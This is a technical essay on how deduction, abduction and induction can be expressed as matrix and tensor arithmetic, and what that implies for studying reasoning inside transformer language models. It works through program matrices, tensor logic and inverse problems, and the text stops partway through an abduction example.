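# Deduction, abduction and induction as arithmetic in language models

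## The three kinds of inference and the arithmetic of a language model

Logicians commonly distinguish three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, abduction guesses at a case that would explain an observation, and induction arrives at a rule from examples. A large language model is a program that continues text entirely by arithmetic on vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers), so any inference it makes is also arithmetic. This follows from how engineers build these models, but it doesn't explain how they make inferences, just as knowing that a chess program runs by switching transistors doesn't explain how it chooses a move.

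When a model infers a cause from a symptom, does it perform an identifiable arithmetic operation, and does that operation differ from the one it performs when it applies a rule? The arithmetic might instead depend on something other than logic, such as topic or sentence pattern, and the names of the three inferences might describe only the text a model produces, not the computation that produces it.

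Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend roughly that view for abduction in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that models generate text from learned associations, without logical rules or hypothesis testing, and that the output looks explanatory because the training text contains people's explanations. They correctly describe the last step, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software picks one. But chance enters only when the software picks. The calculation that produces the probabilities is fixed once training ends, and even though it was learned from statistics, it could still include a step that matches a rule to a case. Finding out requires examining the calculation inside the model, and Floridi and colleagues themselves say that whether models only reproduce surface patterns is still debated.

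### Rule, case and result

The standard definitions go back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce, in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, an essay for the *Popular Science Monthly* of August 1878, built all three inferences out of the same three sentences about a bag of beans. ("Hypothesis" was Peirce's name at the time for what later became abduction.)

| Reasoning mode | Premises | Conclusion |
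|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Case: this handful came out of the bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came out of the bag. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came out of the bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. |

Each reasoning mode takes two of the three sentences (the rule, the case and the result) and supplies the third, which makes the scheme convenient for AI researchers. *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) turns it into three training tasks, each of which hides one of the sentences for a model to fill in. *AbductionRules* (Young, Bao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the scheme with Socrates, who is human and therefore mortal, and omits a different part of the argument for each mode. Corfield, in *deduction,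 induction, abduction*, suggests restating the modes mathematically as composition, extension and lifting, which are three ways of completing a triangle of maps. If the maps are matrices, each mode solves the same equation for a different unknown.

Despite their symmetry, the three kinds of inference differ in strength. True premises guarantee a true conclusion in deduction, but not in abduction, since the white beans on the table may have come from another bag, or in induction, since the next handful may contain a black bean. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, compares the three on whether new information can overturn a conclusion, whether adding premises can invalidate an argument, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the premises. It answers no to all three questions for deduction and yes to all three for both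 abduction and induction, so this comparison does not distinguish abduction from induction.

### Where usage varies

"Abduction" is the most confusing of the three terms because it has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes a historical sense, in which explanatory reasoning generates hypotheses, from the sense now usual among philosophers, in which it justifies them, also called "inference to the best explanation". Peirce mostly used the word in the historical sense, and gave a schema for it: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The entry's supplement, *Peirce on Abduction*, reports an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A already appears in the premises, so someone must have thought of it before the inference began, and the new idea cannot come from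 the inference itself.

Choosing an explanation and inventing one are different computations. Choosing from a list requires scoring each explanation and finding the highest score, as in Corfield's example of a murder with six people in the house. Inventing an explanation requires searching through possibilities that nobody has listed. Salimi and colleagues treat the two as successive stages, hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection, and report that researchers often test only one of them and call it abduction. They attribute some contradictory findings to this practice. One earlier survey suggested that abduction was the easiest of the three kinds of inference for language models, while another group found that models often struggled with abduction despite being good at deduction.

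"Induction" also covers two kinds of inference. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses David Hume's example of bread. Bread of a certain look has always been nourishing, so people conclude both that such bread is nourishing in general and that the next piece will be. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title, which Henderson's replaced, called the first a universal inference and the second a singular predictive inference. According to *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), induction in language models shows up mainly as in-context learning, where a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model handles a new one in the same way. The distinction matters here because the model can do this without ever writing down the rule. Its answers alone cannot establish whether it has anything like a rule inside or gets from the old cases to the new one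 by some other route.

Philosophers also draw the borders between the modes differently. Suppose two-thirds of the beans in a bag are white and someone draws one at random. Peirce counted the conclusion that it is probably white as a deduction, because it runs from rule and case to result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies an inference of the same form as induction: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. It also counts the step from many gray elephants to "all elephants are gray" as abduction if the reasoner accepts the generalisation because it best explains the observations. Peirce himself admitted in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that he had once become so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was peculiar to abduction.

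The 1878 scheme is more practical than the rival definitions for studying the inside of a model, because it sorts inferences by which sentence is missing, and an experimenter can control that. To sort them by whether the reasoner "appeals to explanation", the experimenter would have to know in advance what goes on in the model, which is the question in dispute. For this report, the scheme also has to limit deduction to the strict kind, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion, which excludes Louise's case.

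The difficulty remains even when the modes are written as formulas, as *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* does for language models. The paper defines deduction as reasoning in which every intermediate step follows logically from the input and the earlier steps. It defines abduction as selecting the most probable hypothesis among those that, combined with background knowledge, entail the observation. These formulas specify what a correct answer would be but not how a model reaches one, and the model's actual computation has no explicit "entails" operation.

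### What a transformer computes

The actual computation is fairly short to describe. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual for setting a transformer's weights by hand, lay out the parts in order. (The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, which training normally sets.)

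Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then changes the resulting vectors, one per token. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each activation by three matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The outcome is a score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

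$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the output comes from the best match and the rest from the other two. Theorists often prefer to study "hard" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions, because the exponentials in softmax are difficult to analyse, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) points out. Practical transformers use softmax, so a proof about hard attention applies to a slightly different model.

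The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces every negative number with zero (an operation called ReLU), then multiplies by another matrix and adds another constant:

$$\mathrm{ff}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Some models use other functions in place of ReLU, to much the same effect.

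Each part adds its output to the activation rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel, where every component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Because contributions enter by addition, researchers can add or subtract a vector of their own and observe how the output changes.

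After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The whole computation, from input text to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

Much of this is linear. A step is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and if the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, and so is adding to the residual stream; averaging the value vectors is linear as long as the attention weights stay fixed. The exceptions are:

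- the attention scores, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the input
- softmax
- ReLU
- layer normalisation, a rescaling of each activation that most transformers include and that the description above leaves out
- the choice of a single token at the end.

(The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ break linearity only in a technical sense, by shifting everything by a fixed amount.)

The nonlinear operations are necessary because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix, so a purely linear model would gain nothing from having many layers. It also could not compute "and". Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear function that gives 0 when only $x$ is true and 0 when only $y$ is true must give 0 + 0 = 0 when both are true, but "and" requires 1. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ computes "and" correctly, since it is 1 when both are true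 and 0 otherwise. Any rule with two conditions needs a nonlinear step like this.

To write more than one token, the software picks a token using the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, over many forward passes. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a single pass can perform, but writing out an intermediate result lets later passes use it as input. Floridi and colleagues regard such text as an imitation of how people set out their reasoning. Even if it is, it can affect the answer because later passes take it as input. This does not show that the text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

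### Five claims that need separate evidence

Suppose someone announces that language models perform deduction by matrix arithmetic. That could mean any of the following:

- The inference is expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it. A mathematical construction shows this, and nobody has to train anything.
- Training finds it. The evidence here comes from training experiments, provided the test problems differ enough from the training problems to defeat shortcuts.
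- A given model contains it: some identifiable part of that model carries out the inference, or at least holds the quantities it needs. Researchers look for this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers they train to read a property off the activations.
- The model uses it to reach its answer. This takes intervention: change the suspected part and see whether the answer changes in the way the inference predicts.
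- The result can be verified, in that someone else can check that the conclusion follows. The evidence is a check of the conclusion against its premises, by a person or by a proof-checking program.

Expressibility is the easiest to establish and proves the least. Yang and colleagues show that a feed-forward layer can exactly compute any function from a fixed number of true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output. These functions include fallacies, so the same construction can produce weights for a valid deduction or for concluding that beans must come from the bag because they are white.

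Success in training is stronger evidence, though the model may have learned something other than what the experimenter intended. Young and colleagues concluded that their models had learned abductive techniques that generalised, but also how to exploit the structure of the data. Salimi and colleagues point out that higher accuracy on abduction tests need not mean genuine explanatory inference, and they list the limited understanding of the mechanisms behind abduction among the field's main gaps.

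A probe can also succeed when the information it finds in the activations doesn't affect the output, so showing that the model uses the information requires separate evidence. An intervention that shows use also shows, for that one model, that the inference is expressible and was learned in training, but evidence for those two claims does not show use.

Verifying an answer is independent of explaining how the model computed it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Its model Claude wrote the proof over 11 days, working largely on its own, in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's checker confirms that each step follows, and nobody needs to know what happened in Claude's activations. A researcher could also trace every component behind an answer and find that the answer is wrong. This kind of verification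 suits deduction far better than abduction or induction. For an abduction, a checker can confirm that the rule and the guessed case together entail the result, which is itself a deduction, but it cannot confirm that the guess is true, for example that the beans came from the bag.

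## Deduction as matrix multiplication followed by a threshold

In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), the mathematician George Boole expressed logic as arithmetic. He wrote "and" as multiplication and "not $x$" as $1 - x$, using symbols that could only equal 0 or 1. The product of two such numbers is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 only when both are 1. But if $x$ and $y$ are both 1, then $x + y$ is 2, which is not a truth value, so Boole added only classes that had no members in common. Peirce and others later changed the rule so that 1 + 1 = 1, which makes addition mean "or". Most modern systems that do logic by arithmetic need some version of this fix.

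In 1870 Peirce extended the algebra to relations. A relation such as "loves" or "is a servant of" becomes a table with a row and a column for every person and a 1 wherever the relation holds. Multiplying these two tables as matrices gives a table for "loves a servant of". The entry for Ann and Carl is the sum, over every person $y$, of the product of "Ann loves $y$" and "$y$ is a servant of Carl". It is positive exactly when Ann loves at least one of Carl's servants, and with 1 + 1 = 1 it stays at 1 even if she loves two of them. The logician Irving Copilowish developed the matrix version systematically in 1948. Ai and Muggleton's system depends on multiplying matrices of 0s and 1s to find everything that follows from a chain of relations, and *Boolean Matrix Logic Programming* (2024) cites both Peirce and Copilowish for this step.

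### Rules as rows of a matrix

The modern work starts from Horn rules, which have the form "if $b_1$ and ... and $b_m$, then $h$", with no negation and one conclusion. Given some facts and some Horn rules, forward chaining applies the rules to the facts again and again until nothing new follows. Chiaki Sakama, Katsumi Inoue and Taisuke Sato showed in 2017 how to do this with linear algebra, and Sakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Evaluation of Logic Programs in Vector Spaces*, revised the encoding. A vector lists all the statements, with a 1 for each known fact and a 0 for everything else. The rules go into a program matrix, which has a row and a column for every statement. The row for a statement contains:

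- $1/m$ in the column of each condition, if the statement follows from $m$ conditions joined by "and"
- 1 in the column of each condition, if the conditions are joined by "or"
- 1 on the diagonal, if the statement is a fact, which keeps it true from one step to the next
- 0 everywhere else.

Multiplying the matrix by the vector applies every rule once. A threshold then changes each entry of the result to 1 if it is at least 1 and to 0 otherwise. The procedure repeats both steps until the vector reaches a fixed point, meaning that it stops changing.

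Suppose the rules are "$p$ if $q$ and $r$" and "$q$ if $s$", and the facts are $r$ and $s$. With the statements in the order $p, q, r, s$, the program matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the computation goes as follows.

| Step | Vector $(p, q, r, s)$ | After multiplying by $M$ | After the threshold |
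|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (½, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

In the first step, $p$ gets only ½, because $r$ is true but $q$ is not yet, and the threshold sets it to 0. In the second step, $q$ is true and $p$ gets ½ + ½ = 1. The third step changes nothing, so the procedure stops. *On Linear Algebraic Computation for Logic Programming* (Nguyen, 2022) explains that the weight is $1/m$ so that every condition contributes an equal share of the value required for the conclusion.

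Removing the fact $r$ changes its row to all zeros and makes the starting vector (0, 0, 0, 1). The first step gives (0, 1, 0, 1). The second gives (½, 1, 0, 1), which the threshold cuts back to (0, 1, 0, 1), and the procedure stops with $p$ at 0. That 0 means that $p$ does not follow from the premises, not that $p$ is false.

Sakama and colleagues state as a theorem that the final vector always represents the program's least model, the smallest set of statements that agrees with all the facts and rules. For Horn rules, this set contains exactly the statements that follow from the premises. The procedure is therefore sound, meaning that it derives only statements that follow, and complete, meaning that it derives all of them.

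This guarantee depends on how the rules are encoded. The rules "$p$ if $q$ and $r$" and "$p$ if $s$ and $t$", for example, can't share a row. If the row for $p$ had ½ in all four columns, $q$ and $s$ alone would add up to 1 and make $p$ true, although neither rule applies. Sakama and colleagues avoid this by adding two new statements, $u$ and $v$. The rules become "$u$ if $q$ and $r$", "$v$ if $s$ and $t$" and "$p$ if $u$ or $v$", each with its own row. Rounding can also make a program miss a valid conclusion. A rule with ten conditions has entries of 0.1, and adding 0.1 ten times on an ordinary computer gives slightly less than 1, which falls short of a threshold of exactly 1. Setting the threshold a little below 1, but above the 0.9 that nine conditions would give, fixes this.

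### When the threshold can wait

The threshold is the only non-linear part of the procedure. Without it, repeated multiplications can be combined into one, which is useful in the example. The first row of $M^2$ is (0, 0, ½, ½), which is the row for "$p$ if $r$ and $s$". Squaring $M$ derives this new rule from the two rules given. Multiplying $M^2$ by the starting vector gives (1, 1, 1, 1) in one step, where $M$ needed two.

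Sakama and colleagues show that, for every program without "or" rows, two multiplications followed by one threshold give the same result as a threshold after each. This is because each row computes an average (or is all zeros), and an average of numbers no greater than 1 reaches 1 only if all of them are 1, so partly satisfied conditions can never produce a conclusion.

A program of "and" rules needs only one threshold, at the end, but a program that also contains "or" rules may need one between steps, because "or" rows add without averaging. In the earlier example with rules for $u$, $v$ and $p$, if only $q$ and $s$ are true, $u$ and $v$ are both ½ after one multiplication. A threshold at this point would turn both into 0. Without it, the next multiplication adds the two halves and makes $p$ true, which is the same fallacy as before. Sakama and colleagues therefore square only the "and"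 part of a program and add the "or" rows afterwards.

The aim was to use fast matrix software to speed up reasoning over large databases, and the early results were mixed. On a random program with 200 statements and 20,000 rules, the plain matrix method took 25 seconds to reach the fixed point, while ordinary forward chaining took 6 seconds. Repeated squaring and a trimmed matrix cut the matrix method's time to about half a second, but computing the squares beforehand took nearly five minutes.

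Nguyen, Inoue and Sakama did far better in *Enhancing Linear Algebraic Computation of Logic Programs Using Sparse Representation* (2020) by storing only the non-zero entries, since about 99 per cent of a typical program matrix is zeros. Their method took about 1 second on a random program with 20,000 statements and 320,000 rules. Clasp, a leading logic solver that also handles harder problems, took 34 seconds. A matrix stored this way is close to a list of which conditions belong to which rule, so much of the gain arguably comes from moving back towards the symbolic representation that the matrix replaced.

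### Rules about individuals

In a program matrix each statement is an indivisible unit, like "it is raining". Rules about people or places need variables. Datalog, a simple logic language for querying databases, has rules such as

$$\text{Aunt}(x, z) \leftarrow \text{Sister}(x, y),\ \text{Parent}(y, z)$$

which means that $x$ is $z$'s aunt if $x$ is the sister of some $y$ who is a parent of $z$. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language in which every rule of this kind is an equation between tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of indices (a matrix has two). The aunt rule becomes

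$$A_{xz} = H\Big(\sum_y S_{xy} P_{yz}\Big)$$

where $H$ is a step function that turns positive numbers into 1 and everything else into 0. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Cy's parent, the term for $y$ = Bob is 1 × 1 = 1, and Ann is Cy's aunt. This is Peirce's "loves a servant of" again, with $H$ in place of the rule that 1 + 1 = 1.

Where the program matrix computes "and" by adding fractions and applying a threshold at 1, the aunt rule computes it by multiplication. $H$ then computes "there is some $y$" by reducing any positive count to 1.

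Grefenstette (2013), in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*, had found the same division. The paper represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). Negation is a matrix that swaps the two entries, and each connective, such as "and" or "or", is a three-index tensor that combines two truth values by multiplication. This covers predicate logic (the logic of individuals, properties and relations) without a threshold, as long as the formulas do not contain "all" or "some". It is not linear in the ordinary sense, though, because "and" multiplies its two inputs and is linear only in each one separately. For "all" and "some", the paper suggests a variant with a few non-linear operations. Addition can count the individuals that satisfy a condition, but turning "three of them do" into "some do" takes a step like $H$.

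Recursive rules require repeated multiplication. For example, someone is an ancestor of $z$ if they are a parent of $z$ or an ancestor of one of $z$'s parents. The computation starts with the table of parents and multiplies it by itself to find grandparents. It adds the new pairs to the table, applies $H$, and multiplies the result by the original table of parents, repeating these steps until no new pairs appear.

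Sato (2016), in *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation*, found that for a restricted class of recursive programs the step function can again wait until the end. Sato translates the program into purely linear matrix equations, solves those, and converts the solution back. For ancestors, the trick is to shrink each generation by a small factor $\varepsilon$ and solve

$$\tilde A = \varepsilon (P + \tilde A P)$$

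If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the solution is $\varepsilon P + \varepsilon^2 P^2 + \varepsilon^3 P^3 + \dots$. Its entry for $x$ and $z$ is positive if some chain of parents leads from $x$ to $z$, and 0 otherwise. Replacing every positive entry with 1 gives the ancestor table. This step is nonlinear, although the equation is linear.

In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran the ancestor rule on a family tree from the Bible, with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent-child links. The computation stopped after 74 rounds with 33,945 ancestor pairs. They checked that the result contained every parent link, that another round would add nothing, and that nobody was their own ancestor. These checks would catch a missing pair but not every false one. For example, a table that counted everyone born earlier as an ancestor would pass all three. We can be sure there are no false pairs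 because each multiplication in the equation adds only pairs that the rule supports.

Seventy-four rounds is also more than necessary. Ai and Muggleton square the matrix repeatedly, which doubles the length of the chains at each step, so about seven squarings would cover the same family tree. On dense networks of 5,000 points, where half of all possible links existed, their method took about 300 seconds, compared with 2,810 for Soufflé, a specialised Datalog program. When only 1 per cent of possible links existed, Soufflé was more than four times as fast.

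### Reasoning over embeddings

So far every individual has had its own row and column. Domingos also describes a version closer to a neural network, which represents each individual by an embedding, a vector of $D$ numbers like those in a language model's token table. In the simplest case, the embeddings are random vectors of length 1, and the sum of $N$ individuals' embeddings represents the set containing them. The dot product of someone's embedding with this sum (the total of the entry-by-entry products) tests whether they are in the set. A member's own embedding contributes 1, and the other embeddings contribute noise because random vectors are only approximately perpendicular. Each noise term has a variance of about $1/D$, so $N$ of them together have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N/D}$. When this is small, the result is near 1 for members and near 0 for everyone else, and a threshold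 of ½ separates them.

How well this works depends on the ratio of $N$ to $D$. With 10 individuals in 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is five standard deviations away, and mistakes are extremely rare. With 100 individuals in the same space, the standard deviation is about 0.32 and roughly 6 per cent of non-members will pass as members, so a search through 10,000 people would return several hundred false members.

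Domingos stores relations in a similar way and runs rules directly on the stored form, again with an error that shrinks as $D$ grows. To keep errors from building up over many steps, the program can convert the results back into a plain table, apply the threshold, and embed them again, after every rule if necessary. Here too, the threshold makes the results exact, but how reliably it does so depends on the gap between signal and noise.

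The more ambitious version learns the embeddings from data, so that similar individuals get similar vectors. Facts about one individual then carry over to others in proportion to their similarity, which Domingos regards as a form of analogical reasoning. A setting called temperature controls how far this goes. Each equation passes its result through the function

$$\sigma(x, T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/T}}$$

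which rises from 0 to 1, more steeply the lower the temperature $T$. At $T = 0$, Domingos claims, each individual in effect overlaps only with itself, and the reasoning becomes "purely deductive".

The formula does not achieve this on its own. As $T$ approaches 0, $\sigma$ becomes a step at zero, which turns every positive overlap into 1, however small. Moving the step up to ½, as with random embeddings, removes the small overlaps but not the large ones. Suppose training has given Tokyo and Kyoto embeddings with a dot product of 0.8, and the program stores "is a capital" only for Tokyo. The test for Kyoto returns 0.8, which is above ½, so lowering the temperature pushes the output closer to 1, the wrong answer.

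Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, defend a more careful version of the claim. They accept that tensor logic at zero temperature carries out exact deduction, but only if the embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Such embeddings are a rotated version of the original scheme with one column per individual, so similarity contributes nothing. Above zero temperature, similarity affects the inferences, and deduction is no longer guaranteed to be exact. A system of this kind seems unable to treat Kyoto as similar to Tokyo and also guarantee, in the same inference, that facts about one never carry over to the other. Domingos partly allows for this by letting each rule have its own temperature.

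Domingos also describes the system as "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature", unlike language models, which can hallucinate even at temperature 0. In a language model, temperature affects only the last step, where the software picks a token, whereas in tensor logic it applies to every equation. Even a sound system can reach false conclusions from a false rule, because soundness guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the rules.

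Shah and Zadrozny also tested learned embeddings in a small experiment, training a model on 490 facts that linked capitals to countries and countries to regions. They then multiplied the two relation matrices to find which continent a capital is in, a question absent from the training data. The model answered correctly for all seven cities they list.

A larger test used FB15k-237, a standard benchmark with 14,541 entities and 237 relations, in which a model ranks all the entities as possible answers to a query. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a perfect model scores 1. Tensor logic scored 0.307, while the best current methods reach 0.478. Shah and Zadrozny also tested two-step reasoning by removing the direct links from the training data and having the model find the end of a two-link path by multiplying relation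 matrices. The model scored 0.335, ranking the right answer first 24 per cent and in the top ten 52 per cent of the time.

Shah and Zadrozny read the two-step result as support for Domingos's claim that rules can be chained in embedding space. The result shows that the matrices carry useful information from one step to the next, but it falls well short of deduction. Both links of every path were in the training data, so multiplying the plain tables of 0s and 1s would have produced the right answer every time, though perhaps alongside others. The embeddings had 256 dimensions, which allow at most 256 mutually perpendicular vectors, so this model, with 14,541 entities, could not have met the condition for exact deduction at any temperature.

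### Negation, functions and new individuals

Horn rules exclude negation, and adding it to the program matrix takes much more computation. To handle a rule such as "$s$ if not $t$", Nguyen and colleagues treat "not $t$" as a new statement. Its truth value is unknown at the start, so they run the procedure from every combination of guesses and discard the runs in which $t$ and "not $t$" come out both true or both false. With $k$ negated statements there can be $2^k$ starting vectors, which is 256 for 8 negations, the most in their experiments, and more than a million for 20.

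Negation sometimes takes less computation than this. In Ai and Muggleton's example, a place is foreign to a region if it is not indirectly part of that region. They compute the complete table for "is indirectly part of", then swap its 0s and 1s. This works whenever one can order the rules so that each relation is complete before any rule negates it. It fails for circular pairs such as "$a$ if not $b$" and "$b$ if not $a$".

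The system treats what it cannot derive as false. If the database lacks a border between two regions, the program may conclude that one is foreign to the other, and it will have to withdraw that conclusion if someone adds the border. Salimi and colleagues list as a characteristic of deduction that new information cannot overturn its conclusions. Conclusions drawn from missing facts meet this condition only if the database is complete.

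The fixed size of the tables also limits what tensor logic can express. The older logic language Prolog has function symbols, such as "father of", which a program can apply repeatedly to build endlessly many new terms, such as Ann's father and Ann's father's father. Each new term would need its own row and column, and Rocha and colleagues point out that a tensor of fixed shape has only finitely many. They conclude that tensor logic matches Datalog, which has no function symbols, but not full Prolog. A new individual causes a similar problem, since someone has to enlarge the tables before any rule can apply to it.

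Domingos acknowledges that functions would require unification, a procedure that makes two expressions match by finding values for their variables. For example, it matches "$x$'s father is older than $x$" with "$y$ is older than Ann" by setting $x$ to Ann and $y$ to Ann's father. Domingos gives no tensor equations for unification, but argues that tensor logic can compute anything a computer can, because it can express recurrent neural networks, which theorists have proved to have that power. However, the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision and doesn't provide a practical method of unification.

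Domingos also writes out an entire transformer in about a dozen tensor equations. A Datalog program and a language model can therefore be written in the same notation, but only because both are arithmetic. Someone chose each entry in a program matrix to represent part of a known rule, whereas a trained transformer's weights come from predicting text, and nobody has labelled their rows. These systems show that matrix arithmetic with a threshold can express deduction from Horn rules, but they reason this way because people designed them to, so none of them is evidence about how a trained language model reaches its answers.

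## Abduction and induction as inverse problems

Multiplying a program matrix by a vector of facts carries out one step of deduction. In Peirce's terms, the matrix is the rule, the facts are the case and the product, after the threshold, is the result. Leaving the threshold aside for the moment,

$$\text{result} = \text{rule} \times \text{case}, \qquad y = Mx$$

Deduction multiplies $M$ by $x$ to get $y$. Abduction solves for $x$ given $M$ and $y$, and induction solves for $M$ given pairs of $x$ and $y$. Mathematicians call these inverse problems because they work back from an output to what produced it. Multiplication always gives exactly one answer, but an inverse problem can have no solution, one solution or many.

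Abduction for maps in general means finding a lift. Corfield (2025), in *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, suggests first finding a section, which maps each result back to a case that the rule sends to that result. In Corfield's example, the section maps each flat image to one of the many three-dimensional scenes that would produce it. The counterpart for induction is a retraction, which sends every individual to one in the sample. The nearest-neighbour algorithm does this when it gives a new bird the label of the most similar bird in its records. There are usually many sections and retractions, so Corfield suggests testing the candidates, for instance by deducing further consequences from them.

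### Solving for the case

Suppose that rain wets both the lawn and the street, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn. If the case is (rain, sprinkler) and the result is (lawn wet, street wet), the rule and its inverse are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying an observation by $M^{-1}$ solves for the case:

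| Observation (lawn, street) | Solution (rain, sprinkler) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | The sprinkler was on. |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | It rained. |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | It rained, and the sprinkler was on minus once. |

The first answer is right. The second is only one of two possibilities, because the sprinkler may have been on while it rained. Ordinary arithmetic rules this out because rain and sprinkler together would give the lawn a value of 2, which only the threshold turns back into "wet". The third answer is nonsense, as it should be, because under the rule nothing wets the street without wetting the lawn.

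Suppose someone moves the sprinkler so that it wets the street too. Every entry of $M$ becomes 1, and the matrix no longer has an inverse. If the lawn is wet and the street is dry, the equation has no solution. If both are wet, any two numbers that add up to 1 are a solution, including (1, 0) for rain alone and (0, 1) for the sprinkler alone.

The standard tool for such cases is the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that returns the $x$ closest to satisfying the equation. If several are equally close, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. Here it returns (½, ½), whose sum of squares is ½, compared with 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But nobody would explain anything by half a rainfall and half a sprinkler. A threshold of ½ would turn this answer into "both", and a higher one would turn it into "neither".

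The smallest solution can also be a poor explanation even when fractional values make sense. Let the entries of $x$ be hours of rain, which adds 1 mm of water an hour, and hours of flooding from a burst water main, which adds 10 mm an hour. The lawn and the street are each covered by 10 mm of water. Ten hours of rain would explain this, and so would one hour of flooding. The pseudo-inverse returns about 6 minutes of rain and 59 minutes of flooding, because flooding produces the same amount of water in fewer hours. The calculation doesn't take into account that burst mains are rare. The answer also depends on the choice of units. Measuring the rain in days instead of hours changes it to about 8½ hours of rain and 9 minutes of flooding.

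### Running the program matrix backwards

Nguyen, working with Inoue and Sakama, avoids inverses. The method transposes the program matrix, which means swapping its rows and columns, so that each rule leads from its conclusion back to its conditions. For the rule "$p$ if $q$ and $r$", with the statements in the order $p, q, r$,

$$M^T \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

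Explaining $p$ requires explaining both $q$ and $r$. The entries still add up to 1. Each acceptable hypothesis has a 1 on the diagonal, so it keeps its share from step to step. A statement that is neither a hypothesis nor the conclusion of any rule loses its share. A total below 1 therefore means that part of the observation has no explanation, and the algorithm discards that attempt.

This fails for "wet if rain or sprinkler". The row for "wet" has a 1 for each condition, so the transposed matrix marks both rain and sprinkler, although either alone would be enough. Nguyen therefore uses the matrix only for "and" rules and handles "or" rules by searching for minimal hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would leave it no longer a hitting set.

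In Nguyen's worked example, with household names added, a lamp and a radio are both off. The lamp is off if its bulb has failed or there is no power. The radio is off if it is broken or there is no power. There is no power if the fuse has blown. The acceptable hypotheses are a failed bulb, a broken radio and a blown fuse.

1. The transposed matrix splits the observation into "lamp off" and "radio off", with ½ each.
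2. Each of these has alternative causes, {bulb failed, no power} and {radio broken, no power}. The minimal hitting sets are {no power} and {bulb failed, radio broken}.
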